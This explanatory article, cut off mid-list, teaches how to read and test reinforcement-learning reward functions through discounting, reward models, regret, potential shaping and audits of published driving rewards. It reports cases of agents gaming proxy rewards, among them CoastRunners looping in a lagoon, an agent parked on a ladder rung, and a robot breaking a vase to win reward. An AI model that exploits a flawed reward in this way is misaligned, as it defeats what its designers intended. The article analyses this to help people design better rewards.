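# What a reward function implies for behaviour: how to read it, test it and judge the reading

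## What a reward function states and what it leaves open

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an agent, the system being trained, does or brings about. Reward functions are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. The agent acts, the reward function returns a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Researchers developed the method on games and control problems and now also use it to train large language models.

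People often read a reward function as a statement of how the agent will behave, which is partly right. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argues that whoever understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for and can compare that with what the user wants. But it also lists reasons why an agent with a correct reward may still behave badly.

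### States, policies and returns

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates its argument with a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office. At each time step, such a robot is in some state, which includes its position, the remaining messes and its battery charge. It takes an action, such as moving one square or mopping. The next state depends partly on that action and partly on physics that the robot can't change. The robot's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $r(s,a)$ gives a number at each step.

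Suppose the designers assign 4 points to mopping a coffee spill by a desk and 10 points to mopping a larger spill in the kitchen, and the battery lasts for only one of the two jobs. The robot starts at the desk, so it can have the 4 points immediately, at step 0. The 10 points arrive at step 3, after the walk. Comparing the two plans requires the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the expected return of a policy as $J(\pi)$:

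$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

$T$ is the length of the episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. An optimal policy is one with the highest $J$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the kitchen is worth $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$, and the optimal policy goes to the kitchen. With $\gamma = 0.7$, it is worth 3.43, and the optimal policy mops by the desk. The optimal policy also depends on the building. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 but the corridor is longer, so that the kitchen reward arrives at step 9, the kitchen is worth 3.87, just under the desk's 4, and the optimal policy again mops by the desk.

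The reward numbers were the same throughout, so the optimal policy depends on the discount and the environment as well as the reward function.

With all of those fixed, the reward function determines a ranking of every possible policy by expected return, called the policy order. For agents that run indefinitely, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) ranks one policy above another if its expected total reward is higher at every horizon beyond some length, with any discounting already included in the rewards. The ranking covers mediocre policies as well as the best one, which is useful because training seldom finds the best policy.

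### Written rewards and learned rewards

Designers can write down the reward for some tasks. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that earns 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. Hand-written rewards are also used to train large language models, where developers score answers with unit tests or mathematics checkers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats these "verifiable rewards" as one of the three main sources of reward today, along with judgements by people and by another AI model.

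Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers collect judgements, usually as comparisons between two responses, and train a neural network, called a reward model, to output a number that agrees with them. Leike and colleagues say this separates what to achieve from how to achieve it. They base the approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. In Lambert's account, the language-model case is much simpler to describe than the cleaning robot. The state is a prompt, the action is an entire response, and the response doesn't determine the next prompt. The whole response receives one reward, so there is usually no discounting.

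The standard way to get from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which, as Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, points out, was originally a model for matching players in games of chance and skill. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Write each strength as $e^r$, divide top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$, and the result is

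$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference matters. Rewards of 2 and 1 predict exactly what rewards of 102 and 101 predict, and a score of 102 seen on its own is uninformative.

To fit the model, developers take two responses to each prompt and a judge's choice between them. The network scores both responses, and training adjusts it to reduce the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower, which produces a larger adjustment. Over many judgements of the same pair, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability that a response wins equals its observed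 share of wins. If judges choose response A 80% of the time, the fitted model scores A higher than the other response by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that a reward model fitted to raters' choices approximates their preferences rather than a true reward, which nobody observes, and that pooling the choices of many raters is already a rule for aggregating them. If half the raters choose A nine times in ten and the other half choose B nine times in ten, the pooled share is 50% and the model gives A and B equal rewards, just as it would for raters with no preference between them.

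Sun also argues that the Bradley-Terry form is optional, because a reward model need only put responses in the right order. The right order is enough for picking the best of several responses. I would not extend the argument much further, because the sizes of the differences between rewards also matter when an agent must weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one, or when training subtracts a penalty from the reward.

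### KL divergence and regret

Developers do usually subtract a penalty. Fine-tuning starts from a language model that is already competent, the reference model, and the penalty holds the new policy close to it. With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response, the quantity that training maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term contains the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

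$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more probable the new policy makes a response than the reference model does, averaged over the new policy's own responses. If the reference model gives two responses 50% each and the new policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the two distributions in this example gives 0.51, so the divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

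The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point. Two teams with the same reward model can therefore be aiming at different policies, because they chose a different $\beta$ or a different starting model. (KL divergence also turns up in the fitting of the reward model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the judges' recorded choices and the model's predictions.)

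Regret measures a loss of reward instead of a movement of probabilities. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define it as the shortfall in expected return compared with an optimal policy:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_R(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi)$$

The subscript $R$ names the reward function used to measure regret, and the same behaviour can have different regret under different reward functions. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. Suppose the office above, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the original corridor, has a shortcut that gets the robot to the kitchen spill at step 2 but breaks a vase at step 1. The reward used in training counts only spills. Under it, the shortcut scores $10 \times 0.9^2 = 8.1$ and the careful route scores 7.29, so the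 shortcut is optimal and has zero regret. Now suppose the designers would have subtracted 6 points for the vase had they thought of it. Under that reward, the shortcut scores $8.1 - 6 \times 0.9 = 2.7$. The careful route still scores 7.29 and is now optimal, so the shortcut's regret is 4.59.

The intended reward ranks behaviour as the designers would, and the proxy reward is the one that training uses. Regret means regret under the intended reward unless stated otherwise.

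### Three inferences in one question

Predicting what behaviour a reward function will produce takes three inferences, which fail for different reasons. The first is from the designers' intention to the reward, the second is from the reward to its optimal policy in a given environment, and the third is from that optimal policy to the policy that training yields.

**From intention to reward.** *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the usual setup, in which a designer's preferences are hard to specify exactly and an agent optimises a proxy for them. Wang and colleagues call the difference between the intended and the proxy reward the proxy gap, but they count a reward as misspecified when the proxy fails to preserve the intended ordering. The ordering is the better test, because a proxy that adds 5 points to the intended reward for every response has a gap everywhere but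 does no harm. A puzzle in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, shows a harmful gap. The reward covers only reaching a goal square. A separate performance function, which represents what the designers care about, also deducts 5 points for leaving a box against a wall and 10 for leaving it in a corner. An agent that pushes the box into a corner on its way to the goal therefore loses no reward.

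**From reward to optimal policy.** Designers generally check that a reward leads to good behaviour in the few scenarios they have in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent eventually meets other scenarios, such as a new type of terrain, where optimising the same reward has undesirable results. The longer corridor in the office example is a harmless case of this. A better reward would have covered the new terrain, but the designers could have found the mistake only by working out the optimal policy in a place they hadn't considered, not by rereading the reward.

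**From optimal policy to trained policy.** *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too. It navigated the obstacles skilfully but collected more and more negative reward, even though it could observe the reward and would have scored better by standing still. The reward function was correct throughout, but training had produced a policy of following the partner, which earned high reward as long as the partner was an expert.

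Training can settle on such a policy partly because it stops at policies that are nearly optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. If the return runs from 0 to 1 and the cheese is somewhere else in one maze out of a hundred, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 of expected return, which is within the error of most training runs. But if the cheese is somewhere else in every maze, the same mouse may get nothing.

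An agent's behaviour also depends on the learning process. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compared many reward functions with the same optimal policy and found large differences in how quickly Q-learning, a standard algorithm, reached it. Leike and colleagues describe a "reward-result gap" between the reward supplied and the reward the agent seems, from its behaviour, to be optimising. They list overly sparse rewards, insufficient exploration and stalled training among its causes. The Alignment Forum essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward is better understood as something that shapes an agent's cognition during training than as a statement of the agent's aim.

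Other authors make fewer distinctions. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation as synonymous with or close to reward hacking, which is scoring highly on a proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose. This is misleading for the sphere-visiting agent, because its reward had no flaw to exploit and its score was terrible. A DeepMind scheme, as Analytics India Magazine recounts it, distinguishes the ideal specification (the wishes), the design specification (the blueprint) and the revealed specification (the behaviour). It's a good scheme, but a mismatch between blueprint and behaviour could mean either that somebody misjudged the optimal policy or that training never reached it, and these problems need different remedies.

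### Which question a method answers

Methods for reading a reward function answer different questions, and confusion follows when someone uses the answer to one as the answer to another.

Some methods show which behaviour a reward function rewards. They include solving a small environment exactly, checking whether two rewards rank policies identically, scoring altered responses with a reward model, and optimising a reward in a trial run to see what behaviour results. In the office example, the rewarded behaviour is taking the shortcut past the vase.

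Other readings of a reward function estimate which behaviour is likely. The shortcut's return is only 0.81 higher than the careful route's, so a robot that only tends towards higher returns will sometimes take one and sometimes the other. Control as inference treats reward as evidence about which actions an agent takes and converts such differences in return into probabilities. For a fine-tuned language model, the estimate also requires the reference model.

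When a reward is learned from data, different reward functions can fit the same data equally well, which is called the problem of identifiability. For example, if judges compared only tidy floors with dirty ones, a reward that penalises broken vases fits the comparisons as well as one that ignores them, and more comparisons of the same kind won't distinguish the two.

Experiments on the finished policy are needed to find out what it learned in training. If every large spill in training was in the kitchen, a robot that goes to spills and a robot that goes to the kitchen earned the same reward. To tell which one training produced, someone has to spill coffee in the hallway and watch where the robot goes.

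## Working out what a hand-written reward pays for

Anyone can check a hand-written reward with arithmetic before training an agent on it. The check consists of computing the return of several behaviours, bad ones as well as the intended one, and seeing which is highest. In order, the steps are:

1. List every term in the reward, with its unit and how often it can arrive. One point per metre and one point on arrival look alike in code, but over a kilometre the points per metre add up to 1,000.
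2. Write down candidate behaviours. Besides the intended one, include doing nothing, repeating any action that earns reward, ending the episode early and damaging something on the way.
3. Compute the return of each candidate.
4. Work out the exchange rates between terms, such as how many metres of progress make up for one collision.
5. Repeat the sums with other discount factors, including the one that training will use.

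Step 1 should use the reward values that the agent actually receives. Knox's lecture slides in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* list clipping as a trap and give the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If the training software clips every reward to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty becomes −1, the same size as the reward for arriving.

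### A task and a loop

Suppose finishing a task earns 10 points at the fifth step and ends the episode. The environment also contains a loop that earns 1 point every second step, starting at the second, for as long as the agent keeps going round. Discounting begins after the first step, so the reward at the fifth step shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ four times:

$$G_{\text{finish}} = 10\gamma^4 \qquad G_{\text{loop}} = \gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

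| Behaviour | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finish the task | 0.63 | 6.56 | 9.61 |
| Loop forever | 0.67 | 4.74 | 49.7 |
| Break something and finish one step sooner | 1.25 | 7.29 | 9.70 |

Finishing the task is worth more than looping when the discount factor is 0.9. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 without changing the reward makes looping worth five times as much as finishing, so the optimal policy never finishes.

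The reversal happens because one finish is worth ten loop rewards, which take 20 steps to collect. The discount weights on all steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a factor of 0.9 counts about ten steps in total and 0.99 about a hundred. Ten steps are too few for the loop to catch up. The two returns are equal at factors of about 0.937 and 0.51. Looping has the higher return above 0.937. It also has the higher return below 0.51, because its first point arrives three steps before the 10 for finishing. The behaviour in the last row of the table has a higher return than careful finishing at every discount factor, because the reward has no term for damage.

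A common fix is to subtract a constant from the reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, subtracting 1 makes finishing worth 4.70 and looping −50.3. But subtracting 3 makes finishing worth −5.10, so an agent that can end the episode at the first step, say by driving off a ledge, gets a better return, −3, by doing so. In general, according to Knox's slides, adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged if all possible trajectories from each state have the same length. Most tasks with a goal or a way to fail don't meet that condition.

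The slides also show how easily a reward function can encourage looping. A designer gives an agent on a grid 1 point for each move towards a goal and 0 for any other move. The agent can step away and back forever, earning a point each time it comes back. Knox's alternative is to give −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. The return is then the negative of the time taken, which a person can easily check.

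Loops like this also occur in practice. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress round the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players. Completing the course normally can't produce a score that high, so circling was a better policy under the reward the agent was given.

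DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides learning, and attributes the failure to the reward not being potential-based. Discounting aside, potential-based shaping rewards sum to zero over any path that returns to its starting point, so circling earns nothing extra. According to OpenAI, the targets were part of the game's own scoring system rather than an addition to help the agent learn, and the mistake was to treat the score as the goal.

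### Published rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of arithmetic to rewards from 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They examined ten of the papers closely and wrote to the authors for missing details. They used eight sanity checks, treating failure on any of the first four in the table as a flaw in the reward and failure on the others as a warning.

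| Check | What to look for | Result in the driving papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive instead of for outcomes | 13 of 19 papers had them |
| Preference order | A worse drive with a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving that beats staying parked despite too many crashes | 9 of 9 tolerated more crashes than drunk teenagers have |
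| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits of a trained agent that raise its return | No blatant cases; one racing car stuck to the track centre |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes with no term, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms for one outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward until the agent behaves | All 8 teams that described their process |
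| Incomplete description | No stated discount, time step or ending rule | 9 of 10 papers |

The preference check compares a trip in which the car drives well and crashes halfway with one in which it stays parked. Anyone would choose the parked car, but the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives the crash a higher return. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 per km/h of speed gained, and deducts 2 for leaving the lane entirely and 0.00002 for total damage to the car. On a one-kilometre route, Knox and colleagues calculate a return of 501 for crashing halfway, 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for arriving.

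The penalty for wrecking the car equals the loss of a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A crash also forfeits the points for the rest of the journey, about 500. That loss is enough to rank crashing below arriving, but it doesn't affect the comparison with staying parked, because a parked car doesn't earn those points either. Discounting doesn't help, because the points for progress come before the penalty.

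A reward can also put all three outcomes in the right order and still be far too lenient. The slides by Knox give an example with returns of −50 for a crash, 0 for staying parked and 10 for arriving. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so sending it out beats leaving it parked. Knox and colleagues therefore look for the success rate $p$ at which driving and staying parked come out equal:

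$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

One of the two rewards that passed the preference check, published by Isele and others in 2018, was for crossing intersections. It deducts 0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. A successful turn takes an assumed 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1. Attempting the turn and waiting have equal expected returns when the probability of success, $p$, is 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. Attempting the turn therefore has a higher expected return than waiting unless more than about one attempt in six ends in a crash. For a turn of 20 metres, that break-even rate is one collision per 0.11 km. Discounting by 0.99 per step raises the distance only to about 0.14 km.

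The strictest of the nine rewards breaks even at about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues put that at 2,000 times the crash rate they estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17, so those drivers would crash roughly once every 2,000 km. At the intersection, each successful turn gains 1.8 points over waiting, and 2,000 km contains 100,000 such turns. Moving the break-even point to one collision per 2,000 km would therefore mean raising the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000.

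One objection to a penalty that large is that a learning agent, which crashes often at first, may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designers could start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, but they leave testing this to future work. Their returns also rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, though no plausible change in those assumptions would close a gap like 501 against 0. One of the seven rewards that failed the preference check was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

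The details missing from the last row of the table also affect the arithmetic. Eight of the ten papers examined closely used, or probably used, a discount factor of 0.99 per step, but their steps ranged from 33 milliseconds to 2 seconds, so a hundred steps last 3.3 seconds in one paper and 200 seconds in another.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Designers mostly skip these calculations and adjust a reward until the trained agent does what they want. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 experienced practitioners how they had designed their latest reward, and 92% had used trial and error. The paper then tests how reliable these rewards are.

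The test environment is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gets thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. Each reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions with Q-learning and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true measure during training. They then repeated this with different discount factors and measured the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 had a correlation of 0.07 with the ranking at 0.8 and 0.04 with the ranking at 0.5. One function gave a reward of 0.1 when the agent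 was fed and not thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Over 400,000 steps of training, its agents averaged between about 87,000 and 102,000 fed steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but between about 5,000 and 20,000 with 0.99.

As with the reversal in the loop example, some of this happens because a new discount factor can change the optimal policy. But the rankings were almost as unrelated (0.11) when the researchers changed only the learning rate, which sets how far the algorithm adjusts its estimates after each step and doesn't appear in the return. Part of the sensitivity therefore comes from the learning process, and calculating returns would not have revealed it.

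In a second study, 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly PhD students, had an hour to train the best agent they could in the same environment. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues then computed which policy each submitted reward made optimal. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards made the right behaviour optimal. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47% did, and the rest failed to express the task. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had dropped a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

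The invalid rewards came mainly from how people chose the numbers. Most participants (83%) rated the states one at a time, giving the best state the highest number and the worst the lowest. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for being neither. The optimal policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the rating looks sensible.

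A rough calculation for the hardest layout, where the food is nine steps from the water, shows why. If the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty, it earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps there, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating before thirst sets in, and −1 on each of the nine steps back. That comes to 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. On six trips in ten, the agent gets thirsty before it arrives and does worse. Staying at the water earns roughly 0.2 per step, even counting occasional thirst.

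The percentages come from a one-hour session in one toy environment, and a careful team might do better. But the participants had only four numbers to choose, and a reward that copied the true measure would have worked with any of the available algorithms. Even so, 97% of participants added something to that measure.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

The 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty rewards a step towards eating. Designers often add such rewards because they speed up learning, but even a small one can ruin the result, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show with a constructed example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*.

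The example has three states and two actions, move and stay. In the common state, the reward is 0, and a move succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$, taking the agent to the instrumental state. There the reward is −1, and the agent can stay indefinitely or move to the goal. At the goal, the reward is a large number $M$, but the agent can't stay and returns to the common state. For an office-cleaning robot, the common state might be waiting for somebody to unlock the supply cupboard, the instrumental state might be filling a bucket, and the goal might be a mopped floor.

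Take $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/50$, and measure performance by the average reward per step over a long run.

1. A robot that always moves waits 50 steps on average, then spends one step at the bucket and one at the goal. It earns $20 - 1 = 19$ points every 52 steps, or 0.37 per step. This is the optimal policy.
2. The designers want to encourage progress, so they give filling the bucket +1 instead of −1. That is $M/20$, the proxy that Marklund and colleagues use.
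3. Under the new reward, always moving earns 21 points every 52 steps, or 0.40 per step.
4. Staying at the bucket earns 1 per step, so it is now optimal.
5. Under the true reward, staying at the bucket earns −1 per step, the worst average possible. The robot would have done better to wait by the cupboard forever, for 0.

The same mistake is harmless if the cupboard opens more often. With $\epsilon = 1/15$, a full round takes 17 steps and earns 21 points under the mistaken reward, or 1.24 per step, which is more than staying at the bucket earns. The two strategies earn the same per step at $\epsilon = 1/19$.

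Marklund and colleagues identify two features of the environment that make it so sensitive. First, states with high reward are hard to revisit, as the goal is here because of the long wait. Second, some state leads towards high reward and is easy to revisit, but its own reward is well below average. Before adding a reward for progress, a designer can check for both features by asking how often the agent can collect the reward for reaching the goal and how often it can collect the reward for progress.

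They also prove a more general result about the same three states. The value of a state is the reward an optimal agent can expect from there onwards, relative to its long-run average. Suppose the proxy is a mixture with weight $1-\beta$ on the true reward and $\beta$ on the value, up to scaling and a constant. Then for any fixed $\beta$ above zero, the proxy's optimal policy stays in the instrumental state once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. Their proof shows that for $\beta = 0.1$, any $M$ above 900 with $\epsilon$ below 1/30 is enough. A small weight on the value can still change the rewards a lot, though. Around those limits, a 10% mixture puts the instrumental state about 83 points above the common state, when its true reward is 1 point below.

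The theorem covers only this example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They cite a similar case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal and it learned to circle the goal indefinitely. Learned rewards can contain the same error, because people comparing short clips of behaviour tend to choose the one that leads to a good outcome. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

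### Behaviours nobody listed

These calculations cover only the behaviours that somebody thought to list. The loop example above leaves out an easily missed behaviour that combines two of those listed. Suppose each episode lasts at most 20 steps, with no discounting, and each lap of the loop ends where it began. Finishing immediately returns 10, and so does looping for all 20 steps, so the designers might call it a tie. But an agent that loops for 14 steps and then does the task collects 7 points from the loop and 10 from the task, for a total of 17.

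*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as autonomous driving. It found no comprehensive framework for validating rewards apart from the manual checks by Knox and colleagues.

Testing a reward only in scenarios that look difficult can miss flaws that appear in easy-looking ones. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) used simulated designers, whose true reward the researchers knew, to test a method for picking the environments in which a designer should examine a reward. The method led to better rewards than picking environments at random or picking those that a rule of thumb rated hardest. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the autonomous car crashed on a rather empty road with two human-driven vehicles.

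Collecting more human judgements improves the comparison between a reward's ranking of behaviours and a person's, but it still leaves some behaviours out. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric for how well the two rankings agree, and warns that the metric can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. Even a perfect score doesn't measure agreement on behaviours the person never considered.

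Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that designers will miss cases. Their method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designers wanted in the environments they had in mind, infers which true objectives fit that evidence, and plans cautiously where those objectives conflict. Designers can find the behaviours they missed by training an agent on the reward and watching what it does, which is how OpenAI learned about the lagoon.

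## When two reward functions ask for the same behaviour

The numbers in a reward function can be misleading when read one at a time. For example, in a chain of three states, start, middle and end, the only reward might be 1 point for the step from the middle to the end. A designer could rewrite the function so that the step from the start to the middle gives 5 points and the step from the middle to the end gives −4. An agent that goes from start to end still collects 1 point in total, even though the new numbers look like a prize for getting halfway and a punishment for finishing. It also gains nothing by turning back at the middle, as long as the step back to the start gives −5.

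### Potential shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this kind of rewrite in 1999 and named it potential shaping. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the chain, $\gamma$ is 1, the middle state has a potential of 5 and the other two states have a potential of 0. The reward is $0 + 5 - 0 = 5$ for the step into the middle, $1 + 0 - 5 = -4$ for the step to the end, and $0 + 0 - 5 = -5$ for the step back.

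The agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, so everything in between cancels. Over $T$ steps, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) show in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, the additions sum to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

With a discount factor below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero over time. The second depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

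A plain bonus of 5 points for entering the middle has no such guarantee, because no later penalty cancels it. The table gives returns in the chain with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Reward | Finish immediately | Go back and forth forever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.9 | 0 |
| Plain +5 for entering the middle | 5.9 | 26.3 |
| Potential shaping with $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.9 | 0 |
| Potential shaping with $\gamma = 1$ by mistake | 1.4 | 2.6 |

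In the last row, the designer computed the shaping reward without discounting, then trained with a discount factor of 0.9. On each lap, the agent gains 5 points on the way in and loses only 4.5 on the way back, so the optimal policy never finishes.

Time limits can cause a similar error. The potential of any state that ends the episode has to be zero. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 again and the training software stops the episode while the agent is waiting in the middle, without subtracting the potential of 5. The agent then gets a return of 5 for waiting and 1 for finishing.

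The rule about final states also explains why subtracting a constant from every reward changed the optimal policy in the earlier loop example. In a task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to each step's reward is the same as giving every state a potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$. If the episode can end, the final state can't have that potential, so adding the constant is no longer shaping.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which Gleave and colleagues restate. If an addition to the reward isn't potential shaping, then for some original reward and some environment, the old and new reward functions share no optimal policy. Such an addition may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to check.

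### Same best policy or same ranking

Two rewards can share an optimal policy and still rank the other policies differently. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward $R_1$ preserve its optimal policies in a known environment. Choose any new value $\Psi(s)$ for each state. The new reward $R_2$ must then satisfy

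$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\Psi(S')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal under $R_1$. Here $S'$ is the next state, which may be partly random. The optimal actions attain the new value, and the others can fall short by any amount. An agent choosing once between three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0 would still choose the first if the rewards were 1, −50 and 0.5.

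Far fewer changes preserve the whole policy order. According to a theorem that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) use in *STARC*, only three kinds do, alone or in combination: multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping, and what they call S'-redistribution.

S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose a robot's mopping leaves a floor spotless half the time and streaky half the time. A reward of 10 for spotless and 0 for streaky gives the same expected return as the reverse, because the robot can't influence which result it gets. A designer can also assign any reward to a transition that never happens.

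The two mopping rewards stop being equivalent once the robot gets a better mop. If floors now come out spotless nine times in ten, mopping is worth 9 points under one reward and 1 under the other. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of an action's results change, an S'-redistribution that left expected rewards unchanged in the old environment can give that action any expected reward in the new one. The theorem applies only to rewards that can depend on the resulting state, because there is nothing to redistribute if the reward depends only on the current state and the action.

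| Change to the reward | Optimal policies | Whole policy order | Optimal policies in a changed environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplying by a positive number | Same | Same | Same |
| Potential shaping | Same | Same | Same |
| S'-redistribution | Same | Same | Can differ |
| Making worse actions better or worse, but never optimal | Same | Can differ | Can differ |

The table assumes that the discount factor stays the same.

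Agreement on the best policy is enough only if training finds that policy and the environment stays put. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who ranks three states A, B, C and an agent whose learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. (Equivalence is also one cause of the identifiability problem in learning rewards from data.)

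### Rewriting a reward before reading it

If many reward functions are equivalent, a person may as well read the simplest. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, turn this into a method:

1. Start with any reward function that a computer can evaluate, including a neural network.
2. Add potential shaping with adjustable potentials, either a table with one entry per state or a small neural network.
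3. Choose a cost that is low for readable rewards. One option is the average size of the rewards, ignoring signs, which favours functions that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth ones.
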